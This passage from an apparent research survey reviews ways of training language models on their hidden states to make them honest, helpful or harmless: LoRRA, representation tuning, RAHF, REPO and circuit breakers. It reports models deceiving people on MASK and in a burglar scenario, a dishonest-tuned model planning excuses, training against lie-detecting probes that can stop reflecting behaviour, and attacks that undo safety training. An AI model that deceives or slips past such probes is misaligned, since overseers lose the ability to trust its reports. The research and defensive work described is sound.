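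The one-sentence prompt, which needs no training, beat LoRRA on the smaller model and achieved two thirds of LoRRA's gain on the larger one. On TruthfulQA, asking for truthful answers had not helped. This suggests the two benchmarks measure different failings. A model may stop going along with a misleading request when told that honesty matters more, but the same instruction does little for a model that is repeating a misconception.

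The lie rate can also fall without the model telling the truth more often. Before any intervention, the smaller model was honest on 27.5% of examples and lied on 21.5%, so about half of its results were evasions or missing beliefs. LoRRA could have raised the score by turning lies into honest statements, by making the model vaguer under pressure, or by making its neutral answers less consistent. Ren and colleagues do not break down the results after LoRRA.

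### Hidden-state training on later models

A test on newer models partly fills this gap. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) applied LoRRA-style training to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that it improved honesty on MASK in both. The untrained Llama model scored 20.8%, close to the 18.8% of explicitly honest answers that Ren and colleagues had measured and far from the 76.5% that were not lies. The score therefore seems to be the share of honest answers, which would mean that LoRRA increases that share and does not only replace lies with evasions.

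The size of LoRRA's effect is less clear because its scores appear only in a chart. Steering raised the score by 17.2 points on the Llama model and 6.9 on the Qwen model, and LoRRA raised it by less on both.

A different loss reduced lying much more, but on a much narrower test. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) used a scenario in which the model plays a would-be thief, and a burglar called Bob, who is after the same expensive object, asks which room holds it. They paired prompts about recommending a room to Bob with prompts about recommending one to "yourself". They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its internal vectors for the paired prompts, measured at the output of one attention block.

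| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The prompt contains the true answer, so the model's false recommendations are not due to missing information. But the model may have learned only to name the room it would choose for itself, which is also the honest answer in this scenario. In a treasure-hunt variant, deception disappeared in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral 7B.

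The largest MASK gains from training on hidden states come from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers trained probes to recognise dishonest answers from the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. An adapter then learned to produce states that the probes classify as honest. If z is a probe's score for a token, with positive values meaning dishonest, the loss is

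max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. LoRRA sets an exact target for each hidden state, whereas this loss is zero for any state far enough on the honest side. A second term keeps the model's output probabilities on ordinary requests close to the original model's. The researchers also kept updating the probes as the model changed. In related experiments on harmful requests that used fixed probes, the loss had fallen to zero while the model kept complying.

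Honesty on MASK rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with several. General performance held up, and the answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model replied that the animal was real. However, the test used only 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and the researchers picked the checkpoints by their MASK scores. The 28-point gain is too large for these problems to explain, but the 16-point gain is less secure.

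The training examples, much like LoRRA's contrast vectors, came from models that had been told to lie. In the original model, linear probes scored 0.99 at separating honest from dishonest answers on such examples (0.5 is guessing), but only 0.73 on MASK. Lying on instruction and lying under pressure may therefore look rather different in the hidden states, even though training against the first reduced the second.

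## Representation tuning with a fixed honesty vector

LoRRA computes a new contrast vector for every training text. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) used a simpler target, one fixed honesty vector, and trained it into the weights of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For a comparison that the LoRRA experiments lacked, Ackerman also fine-tuned the same model on honest or dishonest answers with an ordinary output loss, and separately steered the original model with the same vector.

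The work began as a student project for an AI safety course in June 2024, and Ackerman first described it in a forum post, *representation tuning*. The later NeurIPS workshop paper uses a different vector and loss, and some of its tests are different too.

### Finding the vector

Ackerman took true and false statements from the code that Zou and colleagues released, and put each statement into two prompts. One instructed the model to be honest and ended with the correct answer, A for true or B for false. The other instructed it to be dishonest when that benefited it, and ended with the wrong answer.

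The two prompts for a statement therefore differ in the final letter as well as in the instruction. A toy model with two numbers per hidden state shows why this matters:

| Statement | Instruction | Answer | Hidden state at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | A | (3, 1) |
| True | Dishonest | B | (−3, −1) |
| False | Honest | B | (−3, 1) |
| False | Dishonest | A | (3, −1) |

The first number varies with the letter and the second with the instruction. The letter causes more of the variation, so it is the first principal component and honesty is the second. Ackerman saw this pattern in the real model and used the second component. With only true statements, the letter and the instruction would always have changed together, and the analysis could not have separated them.

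For the paper, Ackerman took the vector from a token shortly before the answer. The hidden state there can't depend on a letter that comes later, although it may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Ackerman also analysed the differences between the hidden states of paired prompts instead of the hidden states themselves. Honest and dishonest prompts now separated along the first component, most clearly in layers 8 to 13.

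To find the layers where the vector also affected behaviour, Ackerman steered the model with positive and negative multiples of the vector and checked its answers on a validation set of simple facts. Ackerman trained the vector into the post's models at layer 14, but the two models released on Hugging Face have "l11to17" in their names, which presumably refers to layers 11 to 17.

Ackerman also converted the vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into a prediction. In the middle layers, the highest-scoring tokens related to authenticity at one end of the vector and to deceit at the other. This is fairly weak evidence that the vector represents honest behaviour, because the prompts contained the words "honest" and "dishonest", and a vector that only tracked the topic could give the same tokens.

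How much the honesty vector depends on the way it is computed may also vary between models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared honesty vectors computed from mean differences with ones from logistic regression. In a Llama model the two were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94. In a Qwen model the average was 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Ackerman's results come from one model, so they can't show how well representation tuning works in models where different ways of computing the vector give different directions.

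### The cosine loss and the token loss

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A loss that trains a vector v into the model can be written as

Loss = 1 − cos(h′, v)

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the hidden state h′ is (3, 4). The cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. If training turns the hidden state to (4, 3), the loss falls to 0.2. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave the loss at 0.4.

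Ackerman trained the model toward the opposite of the honesty vector to make it dishonest. The post also describes removing a direction by penalizing similarity to it. After this training, the similarity at layer 14 was zero.

The cosine loss reaches zero only when the hidden state points exactly along v. In the example, the second number would have to be zero, which would erase whatever it encoded about the text. Because a fixed vector gives every token the same target, a model that met it perfectly would have hidden states that differed only in length. LoRRA's targets avoid this because each one starts from the frozen model's hidden state for that token.

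The *representation tuning* post reports training vectors in to arbitrarily low loss with coherent output, but it also warns, somewhat inconsistently, that too low a loss produced nonsense. Ackerman tuned the settings carefully to avoid this. The resulting models' perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text was generally less than 1% higher than the original model's, so they predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A commenter asked for standard tests of ability as well, and Ackerman agreed that the method needed them.

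The paper adds an output loss, the cross-entropy on the desired answer letter:

Loss = a × (1 − cos(h′, v)) + b × cross-entropy

The weights a and b can determine whether the model keeps the information it needs. For example, a hidden state might have a cosine of 0.6 with v and still let the model give the right letter a probability of 0.9. With both weights at 1, its loss is 0.4 + 0.11 = 0.51. A second hidden state that points exactly along v but leaves the right letter with a probability of 0.5, no better than a guess, has a loss of 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, so training pushes the model toward the first. If b is 0.5 instead, the losses become 0.45 and 0.35, and training pushes the model toward the second.

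Ackerman planned from the start to combine the two losses but did not do so in the post, explaining in a reply that the combination was hard to get right and turned out to be unnecessary. The paper does combine them. The added term's target is a single letter, so it is not a retain loss and protects fluent writing only indirectly.

Training changed the value and output matrices of the attention blocks. The output matrix converts what an attention block gathers into the vector that the block adds to the hidden state. Ackerman searched over combinations of blocks and found that training attention blocks, especially their value matrices, was the most effective way to lower the loss and produce the intended answers.

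### Simple facts

The comparison model, called output-tuned here, learned only from the cross-entropy loss on the correct or incorrect letter. In the post, Ackerman trained it at the same layers and blocks as the representation-tuned model, so any difference in behaviour most likely comes from the difference in loss. The paper's version is also a useful ablation because it compares training on both losses with training on the output loss alone.

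The first test used simple statements written by ChatGPT, in the same A-or-B format as the training data but without instructions about honesty. The original model already did well on them, which left little room for honest training to help. Both kinds of training raised accuracy slightly. The representation-tuned model confirmed more of the true statements, and the output-tuned model rejected more of the false ones. Ackerman had also used these statements to choose the layers and steering strengths, so the test was not independent of those choices.

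There was far more room to make the model less honest than more honest, and the output loss was clearly better at making it dishonest. The output-tuned model learned to call true statements false and false statements true. The representation-tuned models tended either to call everything false or to choose almost at random. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, either behavior would make about half the answers wrong without any lying.

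A fixed vector may be poorly suited to this task. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever some internal score is positive, and the score is 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. To lie, the model has to reverse both signs. Adding −3 to every score gives −1 and −5, so the model answers "false" both times. A fixed shift can produce lies only if later layers treat it as a signal to reverse the answer. Steering had a similar effect on the real model, which answered "false" more often as Ackerman pushed it harder toward dishonesty. The vector therefore seems to contain some general tendency to deny things.

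Ackerman also measured how similar the models' hidden states were to the honesty vector while the models answered TruthfulQA questions. The similarity was high at the trained layers of the representation-tuned model, as expected, since the loss rewarded it. It was lower in the output-tuned model than in the original. Ackerman takes this to mean that the output-tuned model reached correct answers by a different mechanism.

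### TruthfulQA and open questions

The second test was a subset of TruthfulQA about misconceptions and superstitions, with one true and one false answer per question. For example, the choices for why matadors wave red capes were that the capes are traditional and that the colour angers bulls. In the post, the representation-tuned honest model did better than the output-tuned one and about as well as steering at its best layer and strength. Training on plain facts with the output loss carried over less well to questions where the false answer is popular.

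The post's third test also used the answer format that had produced the vector. It had 14 questions about everyday conduct, such as whether to tell a boss the real reason for being late. Representation tuning had the strongest effect in both directions, but with 14 questions a score near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

The paper has a better version of this test. The models wrote free answers to 41 questions, some morally ambiguous and some in which lying would serve a purpose, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged which of two answers was more honest. GPT-4's judgements were:

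| Representation tuning compared with | Direction | Representation-tuned answer more honest | Other answer more honest | Tie | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tuning | Honest | 56.1% | 24.4% | 19.5% | 0.048 |
| Output tuning | Dishonest | 14.6% | 68.3% | 17.1% | 0.0006 |
| Steering | Honest | 53.7% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 0.097 |
| Steering | Dishonest | 36.6% | 43.9% | 19.5% | 0.66 |

In the dishonest rows, a lower share in the third column means representation tuning worked better. The clearest result is in the second row, where the output-tuned model gave the more honest answer to 28 of the 41 questions and the representation-tuned model to 6. Claude judged the split to be 31 to 5. The output-tuned model had lied better about simple facts, so it had apparently learned to pick wrong answer letters without learning to lie in its own words.

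The evidence for an advantage over output tuning in the honest direction is much weaker. The p-values were 0.048 with GPT-4 and 0.043 with Claude, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Ackerman concludes that representation tuning had a stronger overall effect than steering, but these judgements give that claim little support. In the dishonest direction, the difference was 18 questions to 15 with GPT-4 and 19 to 13 with Claude, which could easily be due to chance.

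The output-tuned model was also a rather weak baseline, because it was trained to output a single letter, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually uses whole written answers. Training on written lies with an output loss might well have carried over to the open questions. So the study supports a narrower conclusion, that adding a loss on hidden states helped a small set of A-or-B examples affect free text. Like the LoRRA experiments, the study has no control with a random vector.

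Some of the questions measured more than honesty. One asked what to do with a wallet full of cash found in the street, and the dishonest model kept the money and planned excuses in case anyone confronted it. Keeping the wallet is closer to theft than to lying, so the vector may have pushed the model toward playing a generally unscrupulous character. Training at certain layers also produced side effects such as giggling and pretending. When asked what to tell a child about Santa Claus, the honest model drafted a gentle explanation that he isn't real, which is honest, though many parents would not call it the better answer.

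When a commenter asked why training might work better than steering, Ackerman suggested that the right strength was easier to find with training and that training affects every token. In the dishonest model, the direction appeared a few tokens before the answer began. If training works better because it affects those earlier tokens, steering them too might remove some of the difference. The experiment changed both where the vector acted and whether it was in the weights, so it can't separate the two effects.

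### Resistance to later steering

Ackerman then tested whether training for honesty protected a model against steering toward dishonesty. On the TruthfulQA subset, steering affected the representation-tuned model less than the original, and the difference was statistically significant across layers and steering strengths. The output-tuned honest model showed no such protection.

A commenter on *representation tuning* objected that the test favoured the representation-tuned model, because training had pushed its hidden states in the direction opposite to the attack. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the original model's hidden state has a component of 0 along the honesty vector and the trained model's has 2. If steering subtracts 1 from both, the original ends at −1 and the trained model at 1. The trained model stays on the honest side because it started with a larger component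 along that vector, and it might have no protection against a push in another direction.

Ackerman replied that a direct comparison was fair because output tuning was the existing approach and representation tuning the proposed alternative. That is reasonable if the question is which model better withstands this particular vector, but it leaves open whether the representation-tuned model would resist attacks using a different dishonesty vector or a prompt. The commenter suggested automatic attacks that search for harmful prompts, and the post leaves malicious prompting to future work.

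## Learning human preferences from hidden-state differences

LoRRA and representation tuning both start from a concept we can name in a prompt, such as honesty. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to train hidden states toward human preferences in general. Their method, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF), learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

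LoRRA's contrast vectors are useful only if the model already responds differently to requests for truthful and untruthful answers. Zou and colleagues used chat models, whose earlier training had taught them to do so. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without such training must first learn what people prefer. RAHF therefore begins by fine-tuning on the preference pairs with an output loss. It then subtracts the hidden states for a dispreferred condition from those for a preferred one, and trains an adapter to fit the difference. Its two forms differ mainly in the fine-tuning.

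### One model with two instructions

The first form, single-model contrastive instruction tuning (SCIT), teaches one model to behave differently under two instructions. The preferred instruction describes a "good, respectful and honest assistant" and lists 14 qualities, such as being helpful, truthful, safe and interesting. The dispreferred instruction describes a bad and dishonest assistant that may share false information. Training pairs preferred answers with the first instruction and rejected answers with the second.

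For each answer, let P⁺ be its log probability under the matching instruction and P⁻ its log probability under the opposite one. The paper gives this loss:

Loss = −P⁺ − log( exp(P⁺) / (exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻)) )

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which makes the answer more probable under its own instruction. The second rewards the model for assigning the answer a higher probability under that instruction than under the other. According to the paper's appendix, the SCIT experiments left out the first term.

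Suppose a preferred answer has a probability of 0.02 under the preferred instruction and 0.01 under the dispreferred one. The remaining loss is −log(0.02/0.03), or 0.41. If training lowers the second probability to 0.005, the loss falls to 0.22, even though the answer is no more probable under the preferred instruction. So SCIT teaches the model to distinguish the two instructions, but doesn't directly teach it to write better answers.

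This loss resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on preference pairs. DPO measures how much training has raised the log probability of each answer above its value in a frozen reference model, and rewards a larger rise for the preferred answer than for the rejected one:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × (rise for preferred answer − rise for rejected answer) )

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The SCIT loss can also be written as −log σ(P⁺ − P⁻). Unlike DPO, which compares two answers to the same prompt, SCIT compares the same answer under two instructions.

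### Two models, one for each kind of answer

The second form, Dual, fine-tunes two copies of the starting model with ordinary cross-entropy, one on the preferred answers and the other on the rejected ones. This stage uses no special instructions because the different training data already makes the two models differ.

Both forms then process the same question and answer under the two conditions. SCIT runs one model with each instruction in turn. Dual gives the preferred instruction to the model trained on preferred answers and the dispreferred instruction to the other. As in LoRRA, subtracting one condition's hidden states from the other's gives a contrast vector v for each token of the answer. Liu and colleagues add padding before the prompts so that the answers start at the same position.

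The last stage trains an adapter on the starting model with LoRRA's target, h + αv, again with α = 5. The target layers are every second layer between 10 and 20. The two forms used different settings for this stage:

| Setting | SCIT | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained first | One | Two |
| Maximum answer tokens used | 512 | 64 |
| Adapter learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000009 |
| Adapter training steps | 500 | 2,500 |
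| Texts per step | 16 | 8 |

Dual uses only the first 64 tokens of each answer because the instruction's influence fades as the answer gets longer, and including later tokens hurt performance. Any method that gets its contrast from an instruction at the start of a text could have this problem, because far into a long answer, a model can predict the next token mostly from the answer itself.

Multiplying the difference by five assumes that moving further in the same direction produces more of the same quality. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, that the evidence is much stronger for some concepts behaving this way than for all of them doing so. Human preferences combine many concepts, so multiplying may work better for some parts of the difference than for others.

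### Why two models may not line up

Liu and colleagues suggest that training two models separately can misalign their hidden states. Fine-tuning can change what a hidden state's numbers encode without changing the model's answers much, as long as later layers change to match. If the encoding changes differently in the two models, the difference between their hidden states reflects both the preference and these encoding changes.

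Suppose the starting model has the hidden state (2, 1) for some token, and the first number tracks answer quality.

| Form | Preferred condition | Dispreferred condition | Difference | Target with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIT | (2.4, 1.3) | (2.2, 1.3) | (0.2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Dual | (2.4, 1.3) | (2.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.4) | (3, 3) |

In the SCIT row, fine-tuning raised the second number from 1 to 1.3 in both conditions, so subtraction removes the change. In the Dual row, the second number rose in one model and fell in the other, leaving a difference of 0.4. After applying the multiplier, this becomes a push of 2, twice as large as the push toward quality.

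The problem would be far worse for two models trained from scratch, whose hidden states might not correspond at all. Dual's models start as identical copies, so most of their structure should still match after fine-tuning. Some of the drift between them may be useful, since a model trained on preferred answers should differ from one trained on rejected answers.

The published results don't show how much misalignment matters. SCIT did better than Dual on some tests and worse on others. The two forms also differed in learning rate, number of steps and answer length, so misalignment is only one possible reason for the differences in test results.

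### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which, despite the method's name, GPT-4 rated the answers. They compared RAHF with four other ways of training on the same dataset:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains on the preferred answers with cross-entropy.
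- Hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR) trains one model on both kinds of answers with matching instructions. SCIT's first stage is based on it.
- DPO uses the loss given above.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It first trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

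The table below gives the main automatic results. MC2, another score for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, measures how much of the probability that a model assigns to the listed answers goes to the true ones. AlpacaEval gives the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10. ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell harmful sentences from benign ones.

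| Method | TruthfulQA MC2 | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, both turns | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.7% | – | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1% | 73.5% | 4.77 | 49.9% |
| HIR | 46.0% | 61.8% | 4.54 | 43.1% |
| PPO | 48.2% | 44.7% | 4.78 | 48.6% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 83.7% | 5.68 | 59.3% |
| RAHF, Dual | 52.1% | 87.0% | 5.74 | 50.9% |
| RAHF, SCIT | 52.3% | 87.4% | 5.51 | 67.5% |

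SCIT raised MC2 by 9.6 points over the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning gained 6.4 points and DPO 7.8, so most of the improvement came from training on UltraFeedback, whatever the method. SCIT's 1.8-point lead over DPO could be noise, because it is about the size of the test's standard error. Both of RAHF's instructions mention truthfulness, which may have helped on this test.

Liu and colleagues also report an average score over six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. SCIT raised the average from 54.9% to 57.3%, compared with 56.5% for DPO. TruthfulQA accounts for about two thirds of SCIT's gain. The model's scores on the other five benchmarks changed little, so training its hidden states at least did not broadly harm its performance.

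On AlpacaEval, SCIT won on about 30 more of the 805 prompts than DPO, and Dual on about 27 more. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.3 points, so a lead of three to four points is suggestive, but another training run could plausibly remove it. This version of AlpacaEval did not correct for answer length, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. GPT-4 also supplied the training ratings and judged the test answers, which probably raised the scores of every method that learned those ratings well.

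PPO was a weak baseline. It scored almost 29 points below supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, which suggests poor tuning or a poor reward model. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which used a different dataset, PPO did better than DPO on a later, length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, although it severely lowered TruthfulQA scores. Liu and colleagues' claim that RAHF outperformed reinforcement learning from human feedback is true of their PPO model, but it is little evidence of how RAHF would compare with a well-tuned one.

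MT-Bench also gives little support for a general advantage of RAHF over DPO. Dual scores 0.06 higher than DPO, a total of about 9 points across 160 scored answers, and SCIT scores 0.17 lower. Liu and colleagues write that RAHF had the highest score in six of eight first-turn categories, but in their detailed table it leads in only four (role-play, reasoning, mathematics and humanities). DPO leads in writing, information extraction and science, and PPO leads in coding.

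In the same table, the first-turn average of 6.013 for supervised fine-tuning looks like a misprint. It would put supervised fine-tuning above SCIT, which averages 5.925, but the eight category scores for supervised fine-tuning average 5.156, which agrees with its two-turn average of 4.77. RAHF's first-turn advantage over supervised fine-tuning is therefore larger than the difference between the printed averages.

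Liu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Mistral-7B, a more capable model. Dual won 94.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, while DPO won 91.6% and scored 5.18. Dual's MT-Bench lead is much larger than on Llama 2, but DPO may have underperformed on Mistral. It beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.04 points there, compared with 0.9 on Llama 2.

DPO and supervised fine-tuning also used less data than RAHF. Liu and colleagues divided the training set into parts, gave the first part to every method, and kept another for PPO and for RAHF's adapter. The adapter's loss needs no labels, so the additional part gave RAHF more questions and answers but no more preference labels. A fairer test would have given DPO both parts.

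### Human judgments and toxicity

Six volunteers each judged 100 pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful, truthful and harmless answer or calling it a tie. These 600 judgments covered six comparisons, so each comparison probably had about 100.

| Comparison | RAHF better | Tie | Other method better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIT and DPO | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Dual and DPO | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| SCIT and HIR | 79% | 19% | 2% |
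| Dual and HIR | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| SCIT and PPO | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Dual and PPO | 88% | 9% | 3% |

If each row has 100 judgments and we ignore ties, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for SCIT against DPO and 0.11 for Dual. The human result for SCIT is the better evidence that RAHF can improve on DPO, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments. But the rating combines helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so we can't tell which of them improved, and one volunteer's habits could strongly affect the results in a sample this small.

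There is even less evidence on harmlessness. SCIT scored 8.2 points above DPO on ToxiGen, while Dual scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises harmful sentences, so a high score doesn't mean that the model avoids writing them. The experiments also didn't measure an attack success rate, so they don't show whether RAHF makes a model harder to misuse.

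### What the preference training adds

To test whether the first stage was necessary, Liu and colleagues also trained the starting model with LoRRA, which used hidden-state differences but did not learn from the preference pairs. They added a version, LoRRA-Pref, that used only the preferred answers.

| Method | MT-Bench, both turns |
|---|---|
| LoRRA | 4.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.77 |
| LoRRA-Pref | 5.22 |
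| RAHF, SCIT | 5.51 |
| RAHF, Dual | 5.74 |

Plain LoRRA did worse than every other method in the study, including the weak PPO baseline. It scored 2.15 on reasoning questions, compared with 4.70 for Dual, and also did worse than RAHF on AlpacaEval. This is probably because the starting model did not yet associate the two long instructions with better and worse answers, so the contrast vectors contained little useful information. That explanation is consistent with LoRRA's gains on TruthfulQA, where Zou and colleagues used a chat model and a much simpler request.

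Most of the improvement over LoRRA did not require rejected answers. LoRRA-Pref, which does not use them, gained 0.81 points over LoRRA, about three quarters of SCIT's gain and three fifths of Dual's. Learning from rejected answers as well added 0.29 points for SCIT and 0.52 for Dual.

The benefit of the hidden-state stage is clearest in Dual. Its preferred model had the same training as the supervised fine-tuning baseline, which won 73.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the final model won 87.0%. Setting α = 5 took the final model well past the difference between the two teachers, so it did more than copy the better teacher's hidden states. Liu and colleagues aimed to find a direction "even better" than the one from the starting model to the preferred model. RAHF's gain from this stage is substantial, but DPO, a good output loss, achieved most of it too, reaching 83.7% with the same preferred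 model as its reference.

Liu and colleagues recommend RAHF partly because they expect it to be less sensitive to noisy labels than methods such as DPO. This is plausible for the adapter, which is small and may not fit the quirks of individual examples. But the first stage learns directly from the same labels, and no experiment tested the claim by deliberately corrupting them. Liu and colleagues also present the method as computationally light. It avoids PPO's reward model and repeated text generation, but Dual has to fine-tune two whole models before it can train its adapter, so it does not clearly need less compute than DPO.

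### Style as a part of preference

A method that learns general preferences may learn things that have little to do with honesty or safety. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined what models learn from UltraFeedback, the dataset that RAHF used. They left Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained an adapter to strengthen or weaken interpretable features of the hidden states at one layer. They sorted these features into groups, including one for alignment (such as ethics, safety and honesty) and one for style (such as lists, punctuation and formatting).

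With the adapter, style features made up a much larger share of the active features, and alignment features made up a smaller share. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's effect on each group of features and measured the preference loss again.

| Model | Loss with full adapter | Without changes to alignment features | Without changes to style features |
|---|---|---|---|
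| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

In the smaller model, almost all of the measured effect came from style. Alignment features contributed more in the larger model, but still less than style. The adapter also reduced the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.7% to zero.

Ferrao and colleagues trained with an output loss and sorted the features using an automated classifier whose agreement with human labels was only moderate to good, so their numbers don't transfer directly to RAHF. But RAHF's first stage learns from the same pairs, so its contrast vectors probably also contain a good deal of style, which GPT-4 or a human judge may reward. A higher AlpacaEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more honest.

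### Later preference losses on hidden states

Later researchers have mostly moved away from RAHF's method of fitting a difference vector. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite RAHF as an early example of representation control for preferences. They find that DPO can weaken internal effects that oppose the preferred behaviour without removing them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, kept an output loss (DPO or the similar SimPO) for learning the preferences and added a hidden-state loss to limit side effects. Their method, GANPO, trains two small discriminator networks, one for preferred answers and one for rejected ones, to tell the final-layer hidden states of the model in training from those of the reference model. The language model is trained to make its hidden states hard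 to distinguish from the reference model's. The added loss therefore acts as a retain loss, but it compares distributions of hidden states instead of individual vectors.

On UltraFeedback, GANPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

| Model and output loss | Output loss alone | With GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% |
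| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction. A simpler version with a fixed mean-squared-error penalty scored 27.0% on Gemma with DPO, slightly below DPO alone. This suggests that simply holding hidden states in place adds little to DPO. It doesn't show that RAHF's distance loss was a poor choice, because RAHF used distance to reach a new target, while GANPO's penalty keeps the model near the old one.

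The case for putting the preference itself into the hidden-state loss is stronger when an attacker tries to undo the training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the internal vectors behind toxic text remain in a model after DPO and are easy to reactivate. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the internal difference between toxic and nontoxic text. Their method, REPO, trains a discriminator to predict from each token's hidden state whether the token belongs to a toxic or a nontoxic continuation, and trains the language model to make the discriminator fail. A second loss keeps the model's output probabilities on nontoxic text close to the original model's.

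RAHF amplifies the difference between preferred and dispreferred hidden states, whereas REPO tries to erase it. If the last-layer hidden states for a toxic continuation match those for a harmless one, the model's next-token probabilities must match too. REPO's discriminator can find differences that don't lie along a single direction. On GPT-2 Small, training with a two-layer discriminator reduced toxicity on new prompts from 0.51 to 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a single-layer one.

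Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then attacked the trained models by fine-tuning them on ten toxic examples and, separately, by searching for a prefix that pushed their hidden states back toward those of the original model. The scores below are average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.51, and the original Gemma 2B scored 0.49.

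| Model | Attack | REPO, before and after | DPO, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | 0.206, 0.294 | 0.224, 0.357 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Optimised prefix | 0.206, 0.208 | 0.224, 0.660 |
| Gemma 2B | Fine-tuning | 0.215, 0.257 | 0.244, 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B | Optimised prefix | 0.215, 0.217 | 0.244, 0.269 |

The prefix made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model, but hardly affected the REPO version. On Gemma, DPO was fairly robust and REPO's advantage was much smaller. Both models are small and old by current standards. Toxicity is also narrower than human preference, and easier to recognise from individual words than dishonesty.

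*Right Makes Might* (2026) trained models to reason using reinforcement learning with an added loss that aligns the hidden states of verified correct solutions. Applying the same loss to token scores instead gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Hidden states can thus provide a useful training signal that token scores don't, at least when a checker can identify the right answers. RAHF, by contrast, learned only from ratings, which can favour a well-formatted answer over a true one.

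## Representation rerouting against harmful outputs

REPO aims to make toxic text indistinguishable from harmless text inside the model. Representation rerouting has a looser goal. It trains the model until its hidden states for harmful text are orthogonal (at a right angle) to the frozen model's hidden states for the same text. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, it no longer has the states it would need to continue, and its answer often breaks down into nonsense. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in their 2024 paper on "circuit breakers", and later papers usually call it by that name.

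Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data and often fails against attacks left out of that data. Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways but want much the same answer each time. If the hidden states behind that answer are also much the same, then training on harmful answers should work even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The hidden states may differ, however, because each one depends on all the text before it, including the attack.

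### The two datasets

The circuit breaker set contains the text on which the model's hidden states should change. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They planned to test on HarmBench, so they removed every example whose wording overlapped too much with a HarmBench request.

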